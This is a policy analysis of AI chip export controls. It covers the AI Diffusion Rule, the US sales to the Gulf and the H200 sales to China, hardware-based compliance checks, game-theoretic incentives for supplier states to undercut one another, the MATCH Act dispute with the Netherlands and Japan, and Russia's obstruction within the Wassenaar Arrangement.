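Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that buyers could use small orders to get around a country's cap on chips. A buyer could set up several shell companies, each of which could order 1,700 chips without a licence. Thirty of them could get more chips in a year than the cap allowed in three. The article proposed a limit of about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years.

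### Deals with the Gulf and sales to China

The Carnegie article also expressed scepticism about replacing the rule with separate deals for each country. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, and the State and Commerce Departments had too few staff to negotiate dozens more. The article argued that if Washington did bargain with the Gulf states, it should press them to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries.

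The Trump administration announced agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that it dropped the rule. The Emirati agreement included a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 130,000 H100s. Each company could therefore buy more than twice as much computing power as the Biden administration had allotted to its entire country for three years, not counting special approvals.

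The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. For each chip model, the exporter must show that the total processing performance shipped to China will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American buyers.

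An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, but only to check that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed. The test does not cover AI models or their safety.

The Chinese buyer must also describe how it screens its users, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia or six other countries. Military and intelligence users may not have access to the chips. If the buyer or its customers rent out the chips, they need the Bureau's approval to pass model weights trained on those chips to anyone the exporter has not named.

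These checks depend heavily on paperwork. The exporter certifies what a buyer in China will do, and American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre there. If a buyer let a military laboratory use its chips, the Bureau could punish the exporter and refuse the next licence, but the chips would keep working.

The volume cap does not limit any one training run either. A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could sell 500,000 in China. On the assumptions above, a single cluster of those 500,000 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The cap protects American buyers and keeps China's total below that of the United States, but it rises with US sales.

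Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American territory on their way to China. The administration put a 25% tariff on these chips in the same week, which lets it collect revenue from the sales. Washington had pressed allies to limit their own exports, and those allies complained. Beijing was reluctant to let its companies buy the chips.

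In March 2026 the press reported on a draft rule that would have required an American licence for AI chips going to any country, including close allies. Small orders would have received a light review. For the largest clusters, the buyer's government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, has the opposite purpose, which is to get foreign customers to use American technology. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps to sell the packages it selects through means such as loans and diplomatic support. Companies still have to comply with export controls.

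### What the conditions were for

| Measure | Preventing diversion | Securing data centres | Winning investment or sales | Making models safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (dropped) | Caps, resale limits, chip counts every six months | Guards, staff vetting, protected weights | American cloud firms keep half their computing power at home | None |
| Gulf agreements | Reporting on chips | Security requirements | Matching investment in American data centres | None announced |
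| H200 rule | Customer checks, lists of remote users | Description of the buyer's physical security | American buyers first; tariff revenue under a separate order | None |
| March 2026 draft (withdrawn) | Licences for every destination | Commitments by the buyer's government | Investment in American AI | None reported |
| American AI Exports Program | Existing export controls | Security measures in each package | Main purpose | None |

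None of the five belongs to the last group, because none requires the seller or buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report the results, or add safeguards before releasing it.

Two parts of the Diffusion Rule come closest to making chip access conditional on safety commitments. Approved operators could not train models above the frontier threshold outside the United States and its 18 partners, and they could not let anyone use the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. The first condition limited where a company could train a powerful model but set no requirements for how it did so. The second governed how people used the chips, which would have been hard to check from outside the data centre.

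The Bureau also exempted the intentional publication of weights. An operator could lose its approval for letting a thief copy its model, but it would break no condition by posting the same model online. Once a model was public, the Bureau stopped controlling the weights of other models that were no more capable. Treating theft and publication differently makes sense if the aim is to protect an American lead in secret technology, but it would be strange if the aim were to stop terrorists from using a model to design a pathogen. CSIS thought the exemption might even push countries in the middle group towards publishing their models to free the weights from American control.

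### What a safety condition would need

A safety condition would have to be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether an operator had breached it. For example, an operator that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might have to notify a named institute beforehand, let it test the finished model for particular dangers, such as helping users make biological weapons, and delay release until the institute was satisfied.

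Belfield and O'Keefe both propose duties of roughly this kind, but they assume that supplier states would also impose them on their own developers. Those states do not yet fully do so. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to verify the compute figures that developers report. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and in January 2025 the United States revoked its order on reporting large training runs. Buyers would probably ask why they should accept a duty that their suppliers do not enforce at home.

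Someone must also be able to check that operators fulfil the duty. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but tests of a model can miss dangers, as the Pause Button proposal points out. Inspectors could more easily confirm that an operator had declared its chips, reported its large training runs and let the institute carry out its tests. Ansari considers visits to data centres possible now, though they require many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

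The hardest part of making access conditional is penalizing a buyer that breaks its commitments, because chips, unlike reactor fuel, are not used up. A supplier can keep some leverage by delivering in instalments. Under the Diffusion Rule, the limit for an approved company in a capped country would have risen every quarter until the start of 2027. At the end of 2025, such a company could have had at most about 31% of its final allocation, so breaking the rules would have put the rest at risk. Instalments give leverage only while the buyer wants more chips from the same suppliers and has no better offer.

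Suppliers could also keep ownership of the chips and rent out computing. The American government can order an American cloud company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi to cut off a customer, but it cannot cut off the Emirati company G42 from chips that G42 owns. Customers who rent have to accept that a foreign government can switch off their computing at short notice. Many governments that want their own AI industry are buying chips to avoid that risk.

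### Checks built into the chip

Engineers have proposed building the check, and sometimes the penalty, into the hardware. The least demanding proposal is the location check in Belfield's plan. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up the several dozen servers needed to time the chips' replies, and maintaining them for several years, would cost less than a million dollars. The H100 already has a secure area that could send the replies. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. A location check can show that a chip bought for Malaysia is still there, but it can't show anything about the model the chip is training.

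To enforce a limit on training, a chip would have to count its own operations. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari therefore considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Another design would put the AI chip and a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where the processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Engineers could protect one enclosed processor more easily than many scattered parts, but nobody has yet shown how much this design would slow the chip.

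A third design would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each allowing a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the circuit would disable a piece of essential logic until the circuit received a new cryptographic licence. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A similar scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. These designs would add a penalty that works after delivery, which existing export controls lack, but they are still at the research stage.

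A safety condition would also require information about the training run, such as whether the developer ran a particular test on the model. Secure areas on chips could in principle confirm this without revealing the model to the inspector. But according to Ansari, those on current AI chips do not support work spread across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Security researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar areas on Intel's processors.

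Even a perfect compute counter would miss some dangers. Ansari lists ways to improve a model without crossing a compute threshold, including training an existing model further and teaching a small model to imitate a larger one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That is far too little computation to trigger a counter set to detect 10²⁶ FLOP. The condition would therefore have to cover the weights too, because a developer could keep every promise about training and then give the weights to someone else, who could remove the safeguards.

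Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. The IAEA's seals and cameras are meant to reveal tampering, so that a government that breaks one has to explain itself, and chips could be designed to do the same. That might be enough to deter a buyer that values its reputation or its next delivery. It would do less to deter one that had already decided to leave the arrangement, because evidence of tampering would only confirm what others already knew.

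The most serious objection to an off-switch is that few governments would willingly run hospitals, banks or armies on chips that Washington could disable. Some designers suggest that several governments should issue the licences jointly. If a chip needed every member's signature to keep running, any member could shut down a buyer's data centres by refusing to sign, whereas if stopping the chip required unanimity, any member could protect a friendly buyer that had broken its promises. A majority vote would remove both vetoes, but all four existing supplier clubs decide by consensus.

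## What stops a member from selling what the others refuse?

No existing club can forbid a member to sell. Even the Nuclear Suppliers Group's no-undercut rule only requires a government to consult the member that first refused the sale. Whether members hold back depends on what each would gain by selling alone, how soon the others would find out, and what they could do about it.

### The undercutting game

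Suppose two states, A and B, are the only suppliers of a machine that a rival wants. The rival's orders are worth a total of 10 a year. Each supplier values keeping the machine from the rival at 6 a year, but that requires both to refuse, because one seller is enough to equip the rival. The numbers are invented, but the problem usually takes this form.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
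| A sells | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

In any single year, each state does better by selling, whatever the other does. If B refuses, A gets 10 by selling and 6 by refusing. If B sells, A gets 5 by selling and nothing by refusing. So both sell and get 5, although each would get 6 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppliers deal with each other year after year, however, so each can threaten that if the other ever sells alone, it will sell too, permanently. How well this works depends on how much a government cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit received next year. A government with a δ of 0.9 values 10 next year as much as 9 now. Restraint brings 6 every year. Cheating brings 10 once and 5 every year after that. Restraint is at least as good if

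6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. A government that discounts the future more heavily than this will sell.

A penalty makes restraint easier. If the first lone sale also costs the seller 2, perhaps through a fine or lost trade elsewhere, cheating brings 8 in the first year, and the threshold falls to (8 − 6)/(8 − 5), or two-thirds.

The threat weakens if the rival may soon build its own machines, because a government then has more reason to sell while it can. Suppose both governments have a δ of 0.9, but each year there is a 15% chance that the rival finds a substitute, after which nobody's refusal matters. Next year's payoffs then count for only 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 as much as this year's. That is below the 0.8 needed for restraint without the penalty but above the two-thirds needed with it, so restraint holds only with the penalty.

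In the example, A and B would share the orders equally if both sold. Suppose instead that A has the better product and would win 7 of the 10. A then gets more from open competition than from joint restraint, so B's threat to start selling would not deter A, however patient A is. With a δ of 0.9, keeping A from selling would take a one-off penalty of 13, more than the rival's orders are worth in a year. This is roughly the position of the Netherlands in lithography. ASML makes most of the world's DUV machines and the United States makes none, so Washington cannot threaten to take the Chinese orders itself and would need some other form of pressure.

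Members of a security club are also unlikely to retaliate against a sale by permanently selling to the same buyer. If one member armed a rival, the others would hardly want to arm the rival further. In practice, they have tended to punish the seller and keep refusing to sell.

### A secret sale to the Soviet Union

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut ship propellers into the complicated shapes that make submarines quieter, and CoCom's rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting simpler machines, and the ministry let the shipment go. The first machines reached a Leningrad shipyard around the end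 of 1982.

CoCom learned of the sale only in December 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials. The ministry reopened the case after the United States produced more evidence, and Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in 1987.

The punishment came mostly from outside CoCom, which had no penalties of its own. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned the next day. A milder 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary from selling to the United States for three years. It also barred the American government from buying from their parent companies during that time, with exceptions. Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors.

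The military damage from the sale is uncertain. Pentagon officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but other analysts noted that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also found that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviets similar equipment.

The penalty was far larger than the $17 million contract, but it came more than four years after the first delivery. In the undercutting game, if B takes two years to notice A's sales, A collects 10 twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. A four-year delay raises it to about 0.95. Few governments or managers are that patient, and a manager who expects never to be caught will ignore the penalty altogether.

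The Japanese government unintentionally undercut its allies by failing to check what a company had told it. Denial notifications would not have helped, since no member had refused the sale. A club for chips would need licensing officers who inspect goods, and some way for members to check one another's work.

### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment

The dispute over chipmaking machines has been mostly public. The United States acted alone when it restricted sales of equipment to China in October 2022, then asked the Netherlands and Japan, the other two main toolmaking countries, to follow. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published its terms. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better DUV machines in September. Neither government named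 China in its rules.

Chinese customers' share of ASML's equipment sales then rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to an analysis published by the Hindustan Times. The analysis also cites an estimate that China's chip factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and use some of them to make advanced chips.

These figures are weak evidence of undercutting, because most of the sales were of older models that the Dutch rules still allowed. ASML was also filling a backlog of orders, and Chinese firms had good reason to stock up before the rules tightened again. American toolmakers sold heavily to China in the same period. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, puts it at 29.1% in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and says the company expects about 20% in 2026.

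The undercutting game assumes that everyone knows which sales count as undercutting. In 2023 the three governments restricted overlapping but different lists of machines, so each could keep selling machines that another had restricted and still claim to have kept its word.

They differed most over servicing. Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance, so toolmakers station engineers at their customers' factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American companies such as Lam Research and KLA may not service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when they can no longer sell those tools there. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so American firms lost business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept.

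### Pressure through American technology

The United States cannot take ASML's customers, but it can threaten the company's suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, which covers machines built abroad with American technology. A related rule covers foreign goods whose share of controlled American parts exceeds a threshold, usually 25%, which the United States can lower to zero.

This kind of pressure failed badly in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American firms from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June he extended the ban to European companies that made the equipment under American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts. Washington penalised several of them, but Reagan dropped the sanctions in November, and the Soviet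 Union finished the pipeline.

In 2020 the United States required a licence for foreign factories to make chips for Huawei with American tools or software. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. TSMC could not have run its factories without American equipment, and Taiwan's government did not tell it to resist. In 1982, by contrast, the European firms' governments ordered them to deliver.

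The United States has also used the rule as an incentive. In December 2024 it extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. The exemption spared their companies from American licensing, and Washington could withdraw it if their controls proved too loose.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would turn that possibility into a deadline. Its sponsors introduced the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), in April 2026. Later that month its lead sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

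| | Original bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| DUV immersion machines | Named, whatever their precision | Covered through an existing American control-list entry |
| Certain etching and deposition tools | Named | Not named separately |
| Companies whose factories count automatically | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers |
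| Servicing machines in covered factories | Officials refuse licences | Officials require a licence |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The substitute would give American officials 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers and to a comparable standard. Those countries are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any arms-embargoed state that the secretary of state adds.

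The bill would control this equipment in two ways. Listed machines would need a licence to go anywhere in China, and officials would normally refuse it. This is meant to stop a company from buying a machine for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one. Covered factories, which include any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, would face a broader restriction on almost any tool or part with some connection to American technology. An advanced Huawei plant would therefore be covered even though the substitute does not name the company. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt from both controls.

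American diplomats would immediately begin asking the Netherlands, Japan and any other allied producer to adopt the same controls, or controls with "the same practical effect". After 120 days they would report to Congress on the talks and on any further incentives the allies needed. After 240 days the administration would have to certify that every allied supplier had complied or list those that had not. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply.

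If the administration could not certify compliance, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the remaining countries' exports. It could claim authority over the machines directly, restrict the use of essential American components, or withdraw existing exemptions. The goods covered by the bill include any foreign machine with controlled American content, however little, and any that contains a chip presumed to have been made with American tools or software. Since almost every modern machine contains chips, the bill would reach almost any toolmaker.

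According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied these controls could be fined, have assets seized and lose access to American technology. Losing access is the most serious threat for ASML, which gets its light sources from California.

If an ally aligned its rules with those of the United States, Washington could lift the controls on that country's exports, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had "materially weakened" its rules, including by granting licences too freely. In the undercutting game, the restored controls are a penalty that lasts as long as the offence. That fits a supplier like the Netherlands, whose gain from selling would also continue year after year.

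The servicing rules have changed most. The original bill would have stopped companies from maintaining machines in covered factories. The substitute requires them to get permission, though one of its reporting clauses calls for applications to be reviewed "under the same standard", which could mean that officials would usually refuse. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the factories. Spare parts would be harder to replace than the engineers.

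Both House texts of the bill expire after five years, so ChinaTalk exaggerates when it describes the bill as fixing American controls almost permanently, beyond the reach of a future president.

### The sponsors and the allies

The bill's sponsors make a security argument and a fairness argument. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, said that China was using American and allied equipment to modernise its army and pursue AI dominance (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). The fairness argument is that American toolmakers already obey rules that their foreign competitors do not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as closing "the allied gap". Some supporters also distrust their own government. The Commerce Department can now approve individual licences for restricted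 Chinese firms, and writing the restrictions into law would take away much of that freedom (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

The Dutch government says it shares the aim but objects to the method. During a visit to Washington in June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned against "cooperation by force", according to The Standard. He was there to sign the Pax Silica declaration, which brought the Netherlands into an American partnership while it was lobbying against pressure from Congress. By the end of November the government's tone had hardened. Sjoerdsma said the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters, and the foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands wanted to make its own decisions on export controls. On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely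 unwise".

The European Commission sided with the Dutch. On 30 November the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that Europe's existing controls worked and that nothing had leaked. That claim depends on what counts as a leak, since Washington's complaint is mainly about machines that Dutch law allows ASML to sell. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told the ministers he was willing to keep discussing the matter.

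Europe might retaliate. Sjoerdsma said his colleagues agreed that a joint response would be important if the bill passed, but not yet on what it would be, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. France's trade minister told Bloomberg that every EU instrument remained available, though Paris would not "react impulsively". These instruments include a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade, investment and public contracts when a foreign government uses economic pressure on a member state. Its drafters had both China and the United States in mind.

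Japan's government has been less outspoken than the Dutch, although Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. On its own, Japan has been willing since 2023 to require licences for advanced tools, but not to stop its companies from servicing the ones they have sold. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota had privately warned the Japanese government about losing access to critical minerals. Japan would have to accept that risk if it gave in to American pressure, and the bill does not commit the United States to sharing it.

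By December the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in the spring. In June Baumgartner filed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That text would require American officials to consult allies when drawing up the list of equipment. Over the summer the Senate added the bill to its own version of the defence legislation, despite opposition from the White House and the technology industry (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, August 2026).

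On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final package. People who spoke anonymously said he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one was likely, but not certain, to pass. Jetten planned to raise the matter with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

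### When the leader sells

The allies can reply that while Washington was asking them to give up sales of older lithography machines, it was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. Buyers can train AI models on an H200 immediately, whereas making a comparable chip with a lithography machine is a long and difficult process.

A government could consistently sell chips to China but refuse to sell it lithography machines. Chips go out of date, while a lithography machine is "keystone equipment" in the National Academies panel's sense, and each machine helps China do without foreign suppliers.

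Under this policy, Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up most of the trade, but lets an American company keep its own and collects a tariff. CoCom's members could only suspect American officials of this kind of favouritism, but the H200 sales are official policy.

The amounts may be small for now. Eastland reports that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling the licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to a newsletter that the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) posted in July, an earlier version set the ban at two years. Blackwells are a generation ahead of the H200, so the ban as reported would not change the H200 policy.

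Something similar weakened the American position in 1982, when Reagan told European firms to give up the pipeline while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. He had ended a grain embargo the year before. European leaders pointed this out repeatedly. The grain sales suggested that Washington wanted others to pay for its policy, though they had no bearing on how dangerous the pipeline was.

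In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin examined that episode and nearly a hundred other cases of economic sanctions to learn how a state that wants sanctions gets others to join. She found more cooperation when the leading state accepted significant costs itself, and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Accepting visible costs makes a leader's threats and promises more believable, because a government that did not care about the outcome would avoid the expense. This pattern does not prove that the costs caused the cooperation, since leaders may accept higher costs in disputes where their allies are already worried. But it lends some support to the complaint about the H200, because each licence makes it easier for an ally to believe that Washington will accept less than it asks for.

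### Coercion, compensation and shared burdens

In the undercutting game with two equal suppliers, restraint narrowly fails when next year's payoffs count for 0.765 as much as this year's. A club could make it hold with either a one-off penalty of about 0.75 on a lone sale or a payment of about 0.18 a year to each member that keeps refusing. Both are worth the same to the member, but a threat that works costs the leader nothing in the game, while compensation must be paid every year.

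That makes coercion attractive to Congress, but the game leaves out some of its drawbacks. The target may retaliate, as the EU has hinted. Its companies may design American parts out of their products, much as foreign satellite makers did when American controls became too strict. The leader also has to be willing to carry out the threat. The MATCH Act handles this by ordering the Commerce Department to act, but ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum, and the White House opposed the bill in August. An ally might therefore wait to see whether the leader follows through.

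Compensation has worked when the sums were large enough. When the United States organised an embargo on Iraq in 1990, it also led a group of wealthy states that pledged roughly $16 billion, mainly to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which lost heavily from the crisis. Jordan still enforced the embargo less strictly than the others. ASML's sales to China were €9.5 billion in 2025, which is a rough ceiling on the revenue one company could lose in a year. Its lost profit would be much smaller. The United States could also drop some of its new tariffs in exchange for tighter controls. It announced these tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan, the week before the European ministers met in November. So far, the House text would only have officials assess what incentives the allies need. The Senate version puts more emphasis on "positive incentives", according to ChinaTalk.

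But money would answer only part of the Dutch objection. Jetten's government also wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell, and a payment from Washington would not give it that power. Compensation also encourages bargaining, since a member that threatens to sell may be paid more than one that quietly complies.

Sharing the burden means dividing the lost sales so that no member gives up much more than the rest. Suppose again that δ is 0.9 and that, in open competition, A would win 7 of the rival's 10 and B only 3. A will hold back only if it gets at least 7.3 a year from restraint, and B only if it gets at least 3.7. Together they get 12 a year from refusing, but an equal split of 6 each leaves A short. If B transfers between 1.3 and 2.3 a year to A, both do better by refusing. If δ is only 0.765, no such transfer exists, because the two then need 12.35 between them. Members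 that expect China to replace their products soon have a low δ, so their club cannot hold together just by dividing the lost sales more fairly. It would need penalties or a greater shared fear of the consequences of selling.

For chipmaking equipment, the transfer could be a matching sacrifice. The United States could stop licensing H200s for as long as the Netherlands and Japan refused to supply DUV machines and servicing. The governments could also draw up one list together, giving Dutch officials a say in restricting American chips as well as Dutch machines. That would meet Šefčovič's demand for controls agreed among allies, but Congress and the White House would have to let other governments influence what Nvidia may sell. The MATCH Act requires allies to match American controls but has no provision for the United States to match theirs.

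## Should rival powers be admitted?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan disagree over how to restrict China, but they are allies. Some supplier clubs also include countries that treat one another as enemies. Russia belongs to three of the four existing clubs and China to one, while the Australia Group includes neither. The clubs' records help show what an AI club would gain and lose by admitting China.

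### How Russia got into Wassenaar

Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, the body that had spent 45 years keeping technology from Moscow. By the early 1990s Western governments wanted Russia as a trading partner. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, CoCom's members agreed in 1992 to open participation to Central Europe and the former Soviet Union. Russia was also one of the world's largest arms exporters, so a club for conventional arms would have achieved little if Russia could supply buyers the other members refused.

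In return for Russia's admission to the Wassenaar Arrangement, Washington wanted it to stop selling arms to Iran. In 1995 Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish its existing deliveries by the end of 1999. Russia joined Wassenaar the next year. In 2000 it told Washington that it would no longer keep this promise, but it remained a member.

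### What Russia blocked

Russia gained a new reason to obstruct the clubs after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the EU and their partners based their trade restrictions on Russia partly on the clubs' control lists, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's review of 2022 for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Any item that Russia allowed onto a list could therefore become another thing it could not buy.

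Wassenaar's members submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 list review. They agreed on changes to the controls on fast computers and certain lasers, and added some electric motors for submarines. They did not agree on quantum technologies or additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Brockmann expected those items to need more time whatever happened in Ukraine, because when a technology is changing fast, officials struggle to write a technical threshold that will not soon be out of date.

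In 2023 the United States proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement control certain quantum technologies, and Russia reportedly blocked the proposal (Brockmann and Héau, *The multilateral export control regimes*, 2024). The Netherlands said it would propose its own new controls on advanced chipmaking equipment to the Arrangement, but the Dutch trade minister thought agreement unlikely and said Russia might block them.

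Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, so the public evidence for these vetoes is thin. For the quantum items, it comes mainly from the American official then in charge of export controls and from Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former senior official in the same department. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) relies on that testimony and says only that Russia "is reported" to be hampering new controls. The Dutch minister's remark about chipmaking equipment was a forecast. Russia probably stopped some proposals that would otherwise have passed, but its veto does not explain all the delay.

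Russia could obstruct the clubs' other work as well as their control lists. It held the rotating chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime when its invasion of Ukraine began. Most members stopped working with the chair, but Russian officials kept making visits in the club's name, including one to Belarus a week after the invasion. Later, Russia accepted so few candidates for the chair that Brazil led both the missile and nuclear clubs for much of the same period.

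Wassenaar's members cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and the decision would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that other members would probably object too, and that trying to remove one member might lead to the loss of three or four. A later CSIS analysis, *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, found few precedents for expulsion, among them Venezuela's suspension from the South American trade bloc Mercosur. It adds that Russia values its seat partly because it can keep the club from being directed against it.

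### The same controls outside the club

Western governments had already shown in 2022 that they could act together without a club, when 38 countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, restricted exports to Russia. According to SWP, a German foreign policy institute, the breadth of the group surprised both Moscow and Washington. For chips and quantum computers, governments then individually wrote into national law the texts their experts had discussed at Wassenaar. Spain and the Netherlands did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Australia, Japan and Norway tightened their own lists in 2024.

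On 6 September 2024 the United States formalised this practice. It began requiring a licence to export certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools, 3D printing machines and technology for the transistors used in the newest chips to anywhere in the world, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, officials would normally approve sales to close allies, refuse them to China and Russia, and judge the rest case by case.

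Under the exception, a country that adopts a matching control on a technology can get that technology from American firms without a licence. The Commerce Department publishes a table showing which countries qualify for each technology. By November 2024, Japan, Australia and nine European countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies. Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* (2024) describes the exception as a possible turn from multilateral clubs to plurilateral controls.

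The EU had a harder problem, because goods move freely inside its single market. If the Netherlands controls a machine and another member state does not, a buyer can move it to that state and export it from there. The Commission could not write a common list on its own, because individual states hold the seats at Wassenaar and EU law let the Commission update the dual-use list mainly to match what the clubs had agreed. A Russian veto at Wassenaar therefore also blocked the EU update. In May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on a law covering controls that Russia was keeping Wassenaar from formally adopting, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

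The EU found a way under existing law to control items that the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole had never agreed to control. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these as commitments it could put on the EU's control list. It adopted the update on 8 September 2025, and the list took effect on 15 November. The additions include quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Britain brought in similar entries a month later.

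Stratfor's *EU* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the Commission had added items unilaterally for the first time. "Unilaterally" is a slight overstatement, since the Commission still relied on unanimous agreement, but among the 27 EU governments instead of the supplier club's members.

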